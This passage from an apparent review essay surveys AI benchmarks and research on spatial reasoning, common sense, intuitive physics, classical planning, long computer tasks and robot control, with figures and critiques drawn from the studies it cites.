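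The objects in the first view are labelled with letters, and the task is to name the one that doesn't fit. People were right on 84.8% of the 615 pairs, compared with 34.2% for GPT-5, the best model, and 7.9% for guessing. The viewer has to compare each object's position and angle with those of everything around it, because each object looks normal on its own and recognising it doesn't help.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which scored 34.2% at its lowest reasoning setting and 30.2% at its highest, a difference small enough to be chance. On BedBench's questions about the total number of blocks, Qwen and Gemma4-31B averaged 37.4% without written reasoning and 19.8% with the largest budget for it. If a model starts from a wrong view of the scene, thinking for longer may only lead it to build on the mistake. But reasoning can help with some models and tasks, as it did for Astra on two-dimensional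 questions.

Khangaonkar and colleagues also found that most models did much better when the altered object was far away, sometimes by more than 15 points, while people did about equally well with near and far objects. This pattern is strange for a system that works from geometry. The models might instead have picked up traces of editing in some of the images, but the study doesn't establish this. The newest models it covers are from 2025, so it also doesn't show how Astra would do.

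### Finding things out by moving around

In all of these tests, someone else has chosen the pictures. *SpatialWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can move around to see what is out of view, using 760 tasks across eight simulated environments, including homes, streets and simple 3D games. At each step the model receives one picture from its own position, with no map or depth readings, and replies with an action such as moving, turning or picking something up. Software checks whether the final state of the environment meets the goal.

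GPT-5 was the best of 15 models and completed 17.4% of the tasks. The best open model, a version of Qwen 3.5, completed 14.1%. GPT-5 led on household and travel tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the 3D games, which require tracking shapes and positions without realistic scenery. Human annotators had solved every task and recorded their steps, so the tasks are possible, but this doesn't give a human success rate to compare with the 17.4%.

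Gao and colleagues also compared the number of steps in each successful run with the number the annotator had needed. The models that completed the most tasks were not always the most efficient, which suggests that some succeeded by wandering until they found the target. A failed run is harder to interpret than a wrong answer about a photograph, because the model may have misjudged its location, forgotten a room it had already visited, or represented the layout correctly and still chosen a bad order of actions.

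## Common sense about people and objects

Someone looking for milk in an unfamiliar flat heads for the kitchen, because that is where fridges usually are. Common sense is everyday knowledge like this about objects, people and causes, and the ability to use it when it matters. People rarely write it down because their readers already know it. A network trained on text or pictures therefore has to learn much of it indirectly.

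Marcus illustrated the problem with a picture from an article he wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in which a robot saws through the tree branch it is sitting on. He thought it absurd that a robot should need 10,000 or a million trials to learn not to do this. In an interview with Sean Carroll, *Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence and Common Sense*, he described another cartoon, in which someone tells a robot to put away everything in the living room and the robot saws up the couch.

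The branch example requires knowing how things hold each other up, while the couch example requires guessing what the speaker wants. A machine could easily have one ability without the other, so no single test covers common sense. By 2022, a list that Davis maintains had reached 157 benchmarks (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2022).

### The Winograd schema

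For most of the 2010s, researchers who wanted one convincing test of common sense used the Winograd schema, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 and named after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with "small" instead of "large". The test-taker has to say what "it" refers to in each sentence.

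An object doesn't fit in a container if the object is too large or the container is too small. So "it" must be the trophy in the first sentence, where "it" is too large, and the suitcase in the second, where "it" is too small. People work this out so quickly that they seldom notice the ambiguity.

The sentences are paired to defeat shortcuts. Any rule that ignores the changed word will give the same answer to both sentences and get exactly one right. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will answer "suitcase" both times. Since the test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, such a program would score 50% on average, while people score around 95%. Levesque also ruled out pairs that can be solved from word meanings alone, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and the same sentence ending in "carcinogenic", because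 pills can't be pregnant.

Good schemas were hard to write. Davis wrote most of them, at about three an hour, and the set researchers usually report on has only 273 sentences.

The challenge ran as a contest once, in 2016. Six programs attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems before the schemas themselves, and the best got 58%. With 60 items the standard error is about six percentage points, so even the winner had shown very little. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples but didn't help with new ones.

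Language models then solved the test within about three years. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result, 57.1%, to 2018. Vid Kocijan's team reached 72.5% in May 2019, and Keisuke Sakaguchi's team reported 90.1% that November.

A common method needs no explicit knowledge of trophies. The program replaces the pronoun with each candidate *c* in turn and keeps whichever sentence the language model finds more probable:

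$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \; P(\text{sentence with } c \text{ in place of the pronoun})$$

If "because the trophy is too large" is more probable after the opening words than "because the suitcase is too large", the program answers "the trophy".

Some items can be solved with crude word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Kocijan and colleagues cite a count of 37 such sentences among the 273. But a program that solved all 37 and guessed at the rest would score on average only (37 + 118) / 273, or about 57%. The models that reached 90% must have been using much subtler patterns. It is harder to say whether those patterns amount to knowing about sizes and containers.

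Sakaguchi's team also built a harder successor, WinoGrande, with about 44,000 problems written by crowd workers and a filter to remove those that could be solved by word association. Their best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. Kocijan and colleagues complain that many of the crowd-written problems break Levesque's rules. WinoGrande also undermined the original test, because the model that scored 90.1% on the old schemas had first trained on WinoGrande.

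Kocijan's co-authors include Davis, Marcus and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped develop the challenge. They concede that the challenge, though easy for people and easy to score, was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that because people use everyday knowledge to resolve the pronoun, a machine would have to do so too. They also cite work by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found that scores dropped significantly after they tightened the scoring and corrected for flaws in the data and for what models had picked up in training. If stricter scoring requires a model to get both sentences in a pair right, a model that gets 90% of single sentences right may succeed on as few as 80% of the pairs.

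Doubts about the test predate any program that could pass it, so it would be unfair to accuse the critics of moving the goalposts. Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for the task without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, predicted that a smart graduate student could solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did. Hofstadter and Hovy were right about the test, but this doesn't show that the models lacked common sense, only that 90% was weak evidence that they had it. Kocijan and colleagues thought it perhaps even likely that language models would also solve schemas on topics the collection had missed.

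### Possible and impossible events

Children show much common sense about objects long before they can read. Psychologists study it in infants with the violation-of-expectation method. They show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, and if the baby looks longer at the impossible one, they infer that the baby expected something else.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method for machines. Its 1,416 short computer-generated videos test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either continues straight or changes course. Continuing straight is possible only when the path is clear, and changing course only when the brick is there. A model that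 always rates sudden changes of direction as unlikely will therefore be right half the time, for the same reason that the lazy program is right on half of the Winograd sentences.

Multimodal models can answer a direct question about whether the video is plausible. Other networks don't use language, so researchers measure their "surprise" instead. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, is the main example, and follows a design that Yann LeCun proposed. It learns from video by predicting hidden parts of a clip, as vectors rather than as pixels. If *f*_C encodes the frames shown so far, *p* predicts the vectors for what comes next, and *f*_T encodes what actually came next, the surprise is the distance *d* between prediction and outcome:

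$$S = d\big(p(f_C(x)),\, f_T(x)\big)$$

Given a matched pair of videos, the one with the larger *S* counts as the model's choice for the impossible event.

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People (majority of three) | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

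Guessing would score 50%. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best result from about a dozen settings, so even the few points above 50 somewhat overstate how well the models did. The fall from 98.3 to 53.8 is more striking. The older test used simple scenes, and *IntPhys* (2018) reports that people misjudged about half the clips in its hardest hidden-object condition, so a high score there was never a good measure of human-like understanding. In the new test, objects stay hidden for longer, and Bordes and colleagues think the models' short memory is part of the problem. They also moved the camera in some videos, but the models did about as badly when it stayed still.

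### Whether prediction error measures surprise

The approach assumes that a network which has captured real physical principles will predict plausible videos better than implausible ones, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains. This happens in simple cases. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), a small network's error rose consistently when an object in a plain simulated scene jumped to a random place.

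Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested the assumption more strictly in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. They rendered a ball above either a solid platform or an opening, and the ball either stopped at platform height or fell past it.

| | Solid platform | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | possible | impossible |
| Ball falls | impossible | possible |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, in both columns. Over the opening this looks like an understanding of gravity, but on the platform it means the error was higher for a ball landing normally than for one passing through a solid surface. Hristov and colleagues used a single cut-off for calling a video impossible, which gave the right answer 80.7% of the time over the opening and 27.1% on the platform. Testing only the opening would have given a very misleading result.

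The network may still hold information that its prediction error doesn't reveal. Hristov's team trained a linear classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal vectors to distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2. It was 57.9% accurate on scenes not used in training, compared with 50.0% for basic pixel statistics. More flexible classifiers seem to extract more. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), a classifier that could compare moments in time did much better than a linear one, and its accuracy collapsed when it received only a single frame. So the vectors carry some relevant information about motion, though a classifier needs labelled examples to learn where to find it.

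Training on more suitable material also helps a little. On GRASP, another collection of matched possible and impossible videos, *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, 55.6% after extra training on video alone, and 57.8% for a version that also learned from physical measurements over time. The measurements therefore added only about two points.

General-purpose models also struggle with physical reasoning. Physion++ tests whether viewers can predict if two objects will touch when the objects' weight or friction can only be worked out from how they move. *PhysMind* (2026) scores models on pairs of videos that start the final stage with the same layout but have different outcomes. GPT-5.5 got both videos in a pair right 22.4% of the time, about the same as guessing (22.9%). A method that first turned the video into a runnable simulation got only 27.1%.

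Video generators must produce the outcome instead of judging it. *The Flip Test* (2026) also used pairs of scenes, and had two language models judge which outcome each generated video showed. No video model got more than 31.3% of the "real" pairs right, whereas AI agents exceeded 90%. One judge agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample. Errors at that rate could change a score considerably, but they would have to be very one-sided to account for this gap.

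None of these results covers GPT-6 Astra on IntPhys 2. Meta's *Leaderboard* keeps the answers to the 344 held-out videos private, so a high score there would be harder to dismiss as memorisation than a high score on the Winograd schemas was.

### Trick questions about everyday life

Text-only questions remove the difficulty of seeing. SimpleBench consists of puzzles that need no special knowledge but contain a distraction. In one published example, Beth puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes. The puzzle includes enough numbers for an averaging problem, but the question is how many whole cubes are left in the pan. The answer is none, because they melt.

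The benchmark's site, SimpleBench, lists a human score of 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% at first, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. The human score is rather unreliable because, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, it comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions. A model could score above 84% without anyone knowing whether it had outperformed a typical person.

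In early 2026 a much shorter question spread widely. Someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. According to *BrainBench* (2026), most of the 53 models in one test recommended walking.

These models very likely encode the fact that a car wash washes cars. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several conditions. Without further instructions, the model never answered correctly. Adding information about the user, including where the car was parked, raised accuracy to 30%. Requiring the model to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%, even though this added no new facts. Jo suggests that stating the goal first brings out the unstated condition. This is plausible because the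 model writes one token at a time, so "get the car washed" is already in the text when it produces its recommendation.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that the effect was fragile. With the same kind of instruction on its own, Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 trials. When the instruction was inside a longer prompt, like those companies use in their products, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. The model was the same throughout, so the prompt affected whether it used knowledge it already had.

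*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 questions. Each asks for a plan or a calculation that rests on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. To pass, a model has to identify the problem and decline to produce the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight scored below 30%. Wu's team rewrote and selected the questions until a strong model failed them, so these percentages don't show how often people would run into such errors.

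To investigate the cause, Wu and colleagues took cases from four models in which the output mentioned the problem but continued with the plan anyway. They asked about the underlying fact again without the misleading task, and over 90% of the answers were correct. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it.

For the cases they re-asked this is convincing, but a model that has just mentioned the problem has already shown that it knows about it. Those cases made up roughly three fifths of GLM-5.1's failures and only about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's. The rest, where the model may never have noticed anything wrong, could still include some missing knowledge. Telling models to check first whether the task was feasible did raise scores across the whole benchmark, which suggests that much of that knowledge was there too. (Every question in SaliTrap is a trap, though, so the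 test doesn't show whether the warning also makes models suspicious of sensible requests.)

### Learned from text or patched

One interpretation is that language models have acquired a lot of common sense from text, even though people state little of it outright. Representing what fits into what and who is likely to be angry helps a model predict what comes next in millions of stories about packing, cooking and arguing. On this view, the car wash error is like the mistakes people make on trick questions, and better reasoning habits will reduce it.

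The other reading is that models come to pass particular tests because, once a test is known, developers train for it or its answers enter the training data. A model trained on similar problems solved the Winograd schemas. A later model may answer the car wash question correctly because the question went viral and the answer is now all over the internet. The same may be happening with intuitive physics. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released 1.5 million training samples on hidden and solid objects together with a 300-question exam, and the video model they trained on those samples ranked best in its category.

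*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (Motamed, 2026) describes a similar split over video generators, between people who think they learn physical principles and people who think they reuse patterns from their training data. To test this, Motamed has models continue videos of situations unlike those they trained on. A similar test for text would change a familiar question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong. An example is "My car is ready to collect from the car wash 100 metres away. Should I walk or drive there?" Now the answer is to walk. A model that had only learned to say "drive" would fail, while one that keeps track of where the car is would get both versions right.

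It would also help to know whether a model can use what it is shown to correct what it remembers. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantiPhy*, found that multimodal models asked for numerical answers about moving objects relied more on remembered facts about the world than on the video and text they were given. Such facts are real knowledge, but they fail in unusual cases, where common sense often matters most.

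For text, the evidence favours the first reading more than I think Marcus would have expected, with the large reservation that models apply their knowledge unreliably. For video, the evidence favours it much less, at least for the models that researchers have tested. The best check on both would be to test whether a model can use the same fact in several tasks. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the facts about objects and containers are the same whether someone is reading the trophy sentence, watching a person pack, or programming a robot to load a box. On BedBench, the best model judged from pictures whether an object would fit in a box more accurately than people did, so this knowledge is apparently not confined to pronouns. Packing the suitcase would be a harder test, because the model would also have to choose what goes in first.

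## Planning a sequence of actions

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. Choosing what to put in a suitcase first is a small example. Marcus listed planning among the abilities that deep learning lacked. It is unusually easy to test, because a short program can check whether a plan works.

### What a planning problem is

In classical planning, the simplest kind, nothing changes unless the planner acts, and every action has a known result. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true (*add*) and the facts it makes false (*del*). If the state *s* meets the preconditions of the action *a*, carrying out *a* leads to the state

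$$s' = \big(s \setminus \text{del}(a)\big) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. It can hold only one block at a time and can take only clear blocks, which have nothing on top.

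Suppose block C is on A, B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

| Step | Action | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | The hand holds C, and A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | The hand holds A |
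| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B, and B is on C |

The two halves of the goal interfere with each other. Putting A on B first achieves one half, but A has to come off again before B can go onto C. Putting B on C straight away buries A under both. Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, and early planners that worked on one half of the goal at a time failed on it.

### How a classical planner searches

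Three blocks can form 13 arrangements, so a program could examine them all, but ten blocks can form almost 59 million. A classical planner therefore keeps a list of the states it has reached but not yet explored. It chooses which one to explore next using a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

One common heuristic solves an easier version of the problem, in which actions never make anything false. From the starting position above, this version takes five actions. Step 2 is unnecessary because the hand still counts as empty while it holds C.

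The hand can start by unstacking C, which gives an estimate of 5, or by picking up B, which gives an estimate of 4. The planner mistakenly explores picking up B first because its estimate is lower. It then stacks B on C, finds that every move from there leads back to a state it has already visited, and returns to the other option. The mistake only wastes a little time, because the planner is exploring possibilities and hasn't moved any real blocks. Given enough time and memory, a planner that searches this way will find a plan if there is one.

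LAMA, a planner from 2010 that researchers still use for comparison, also looks for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. In the example, "A is clear" is a landmark.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A validator starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and then checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. This takes one pass through the plan and doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Planners and validators are examples of the symbolic AI that Marcus wanted to combine with neural networks.

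### PlanBench and the disguised names

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on problems of this kind. The prompt describes the rules of Blocksworld in English, gives one solved example and asks for a plan for a new arrangement. The main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them and an earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT-3, solved 6.8%.

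Another task in PlanBench is to predict the state that results from a sequence of actions. This requires no search, but GPT-4 was right only 31.8% of the time. Much of its trouble with planning apparently came from keeping track of the blocks, not only from choosing the moves.

The best-known part of PlanBench disguises the names of actions and conditions. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists one such vocabulary, in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". The rules stay the same, so a classical planner does equally well on both versions. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4's score fell from 34.3% to 4.3% on the disguised version, where no ordinary language model reached 5%. When the researchers told GPT-4 how to translate the disguised words back, it still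 solved only 10% of the problems.

People would presumably find the disguised version harder too, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model can't plan. But a drop this large suggests that GPT-4 was relying on familiar text about stacking blocks. The language model tested in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* had not been trained on the disguised names. It solved none of the disguised problems and tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

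The first reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, changed the results within months. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, or 37.3% when the names were random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, and it solved 23.6%. When they made 100 problems impossible, it correctly labelled only 27 as impossible and gave a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the standard problems in about a quarter of a second each.

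### Frontier models against classical planners

A year later the gap had nearly closed. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These are much harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of over 1,000 steps. The planners included DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which each won a track of the 2023 competition, and had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. The language models had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validator checked all their plans. The researchers later added newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

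| | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner, Scorpion Maidu, is small and depends on which domains are in the test. In Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) and Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts), Gemini solved 89 of 90 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156.

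Spanner is probably awkward for planners because the heuristic described above ignores what actions use up. Each spanner works only once and the agent can't walk back for more, but the heuristic will estimate that one spanner is enough for all the nuts. A model that reads the rules can infer that it should take every spanner it passes. Miconic, in which an elevator delivers passengers, is at the other extreme. The planners solved all 45 tasks and Gemini solved 36.

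More surprisingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks when the names were random, while GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its total and DeepSeek-R1 two fifths. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the domains from their structure. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, without any of the usual words. It may have used what it remembered about these domains. But it never recognised the other four and lost just 7 tasks in each group, so memory of particular puzzles can't explain most of its score.

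This is strong evidence against the prediction that planning would need a different kind of machinery. The models wrote the plans without help from a symbolic planner, but they may not have searched as a planner does. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block, so the task becomes one of keeping track of the blocks over many steps. The resulting plans are valid, which was all the study required, but they can be longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

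The planners also need less computing hardware. They run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. The comparison covers only tasks whose rules have already been formally written out, unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and long runs of moves

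Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), a few months before this comparison. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others were a checker-swapping puzzle, a river-crossing puzzle and Blocksworld.

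Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, these models wrote out less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

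The Tower of Hanoi result is less clear than it looks, because the number of moves grows so quickly. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run is

$$P = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

| Disks | Moves | Flawless runs at 99.9% per move | Flawless runs at 99.3% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
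| 5 | 31 | 97% | 80% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 41% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 17% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.08% |

So a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would still fail about two thirds of the ten-disk puzzles. The models in the study were less accurate. With about ten disks, they typically made their first mistake within roughly the first 100 moves, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate, scores would fall from 80% with five disks to almost nothing with ten, even if the model never got worse at choosing a move. The observed collapse, which began at seven or eight disks, looks much like this. The collapse therefore doesn't require a threshold beyond which the models stop reasoning, though a constant error rate doesn't explain why they wrote less.

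Critics raised two other objections, the first about output limits. Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens. If writing a move takes ten tokens, a ten-disk solution needs about 10,000, but a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. The limit could therefore explain failures on the largest puzzles but not those on eight or ten disks.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) avoided the limit by asking for a program that prints the solution. In preliminary tests with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the method, which is to move all but the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, and put the rest back on top, but not that they could carry it out, which is what the original test measured. The program is also in many textbooks. The comment argues more convincingly that a puzzle with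 a long solution isn't necessarily hard to plan, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to choose. A puzzle with fewer moves may need much more search.

The second objection was that some puzzles had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out. The river crossing involves pairs of people who distrust the other pairs. For four or more pairs, the boat in the study held three people, which makes the puzzle solvable for four or five pairs but impossible for six or more. It is a mistake to count a model as wrong for not solving an impossible puzzle. A good planner should say that no plan exists, and o1-preview's 27 out of 100 suggests that models of that period often didn't, but that ability would need to be scored separately. The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, so this objection doesn't affect those results.

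Results from later models also make the pessimistic conclusion harder to defend. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, several models found valid plans of over 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for the elevator. A model would need about 99.96% accuracy per step to have even a 50% chance of writing a plan that long without a fatal error.

### Long tasks on a computer

Outside puzzles, a planner can often notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent makes an error at each step with probability *e*, and catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors, its chance of finishing *N* steps is

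$$P = \big(1 - e(1 - c)\big)^{N}$$

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and never notices will almost certainly fail a task of 1,023 steps. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it succeeds 36% of the time, and if it repairs 99%, it succeeds 90% of the time. Noticing errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them in long tasks.

Software work gives an agent many chances to do this, because a faulty program usually crashes or fails a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon on such work, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos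 Preview.

The newest models have reached the limit of what the suite can measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show how much further these models can go. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length.

### Planning with a robot

A robot can't undo dropping a cup the way a programmer can undo a change to code. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra controls simulated robots on 12 benchmarks. These include tasks for robot arms, humanoids and multi-fingered hands, as well as household chores and navigation. In most of the arm tasks, Astra looks at camera images, decides where the gripper should go, sees the result and decides again, so it chooses the movements as well as the plan.

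Astra's results depend a great deal on its having been able to study successful demonstrations beforehand. In RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots, it had ten demonstrations for most tasks. Astra used the demonstrations to write a package of notes, example movements and helper programs, which stayed fixed during the test. Astra's weights didn't change. Cai and colleagues consider this fair because specialist robot models train on the same demonstrations. On four humanoid tasks, the package raised Astra's success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%.

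The second condition is that Astra could take up to ten times the normal number of steps. The table shows some of the results. For runs that the team extended, it gives scores at both the normal and the extended limit.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Best earlier result | Astra at the normal limit | Astra at up to ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long | Long chains of tabletop actions | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
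| DexJoCo | Multi-fingered hands | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
| RoboDojo | Two-armed manipulation | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| RoboLab (no demonstrations) | Tabletop manipulation | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| Bench2Dex | Two multi-fingered hands | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| BEHAVIOR | Household chores | 14.8% | 37.0% | not tested |
| LHPR-VLN | Navigation in several stages | 5.3% | 25.4% | 28.9% |

The earlier results all used the normal limit, so comparing RoboDojo's 81.9% with 31.4% would be misleading. At the normal limit, Astra was slightly behind, but it reached 54.2% there when it could review and correct the movements suggested by a specialist robot model, which scored only 6.9% alone. On DexJoCo, Astra nearly doubled the best earlier score without any extra steps.

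The extra steps tripled Astra's score on RoboDojo because it detected failed attempts and tried again, the kind of repair that improves the result under the formula above. They helped much less on LHPR-VLN, where Astra has to visit several places in order and sometimes lost track of its route.

A frequent cause of Astra's failures was misjudging whether an action had worked. In a task that involved hanging mugs on pegs, Astra judged that a mug was hung because its handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the peg wasn't through the handle and the mug ended up on the table. An overlap in a flat image doesn't show which object is in front, so the planning failed partly because Astra didn't perceive depth.

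Some errors couldn't be undone. In a pouring task the cup tipped over early, and though Astra set it upright and continued, the liquid was already on the table. In other runs Astra undid some of its own progress. In one, it had put away a laptop and hung up some headphones, then went back to adjust one earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand. This resembles the three-block problem, where one action can undo what another achieved. In Blocksworld the rules list everything an action makes false, but a robot has to foresee these effects or notice them afterwards.

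Cai and colleagues also ran Astra on eight real robots, with written instructions from people but no demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, 0 of 11 trials of inserting a plug, and 9 of 23 trials of navigation and search with a wheeled robot. With a pair of multi-fingered hands, Astra failed to grasp anything in three trials. After a person wrote the basic grasping movements for it, it succeeded in all three trials.

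One real-world trial counts against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that models lack "active observation". Astra had to put a flower into a vase but couldn't see the opening, because the flower blocked the camera on the arm holding it. It moved the robot's other arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower.

Real robots can rarely take ten times as many steps, because motors overheat and a gripper that touches the table while folding thin cloth can trigger a safety stop that ends the trial. Astra is also slow. The normal limits on RoboDojo allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. With the longer limit, an episode took over three hours on average. On LIBERO-Ultra-Long, each episode used about nine million tokens, which costs roughly $9 by the team's rule of thumb.

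Classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the planner acts, and most simulators preserve this assumption by pausing while the model computes its next action. Cai and colleagues built a simulated flat in which time keeps running. They report only a few episodes, which show what can go wrong but not how often. In one, Astra was frying an egg and correctly decided to turn the burner off once the egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds later, and by then the egg had charred.

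## Analogy and abstract patterns

A model that can solve block-stacking problems could solve PlanBench's disguised versions by matching "feast" to "unstack". Applying a relation from one case to another in this way is analogy, which Marcus also listed among the abilities that deep learning lacked.

One of the simplest tests of analogy uses strings of letters, an idea of Douglas Hofstadter's from the 1980s. If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people say ijl. They notice that the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet, and they make the same move from k. In symbols, the rule is

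$$(x_1, x_2, x_3) \rightarrow (x_1, x_2, s(x_3))$$

where *s*(*x*) is the letter after *x*. The answer ijd also fits the example, if the rule is to replace the last letter with d, but people rarely choose it. Researchers therefore count the answer that people usually prefer as correct.

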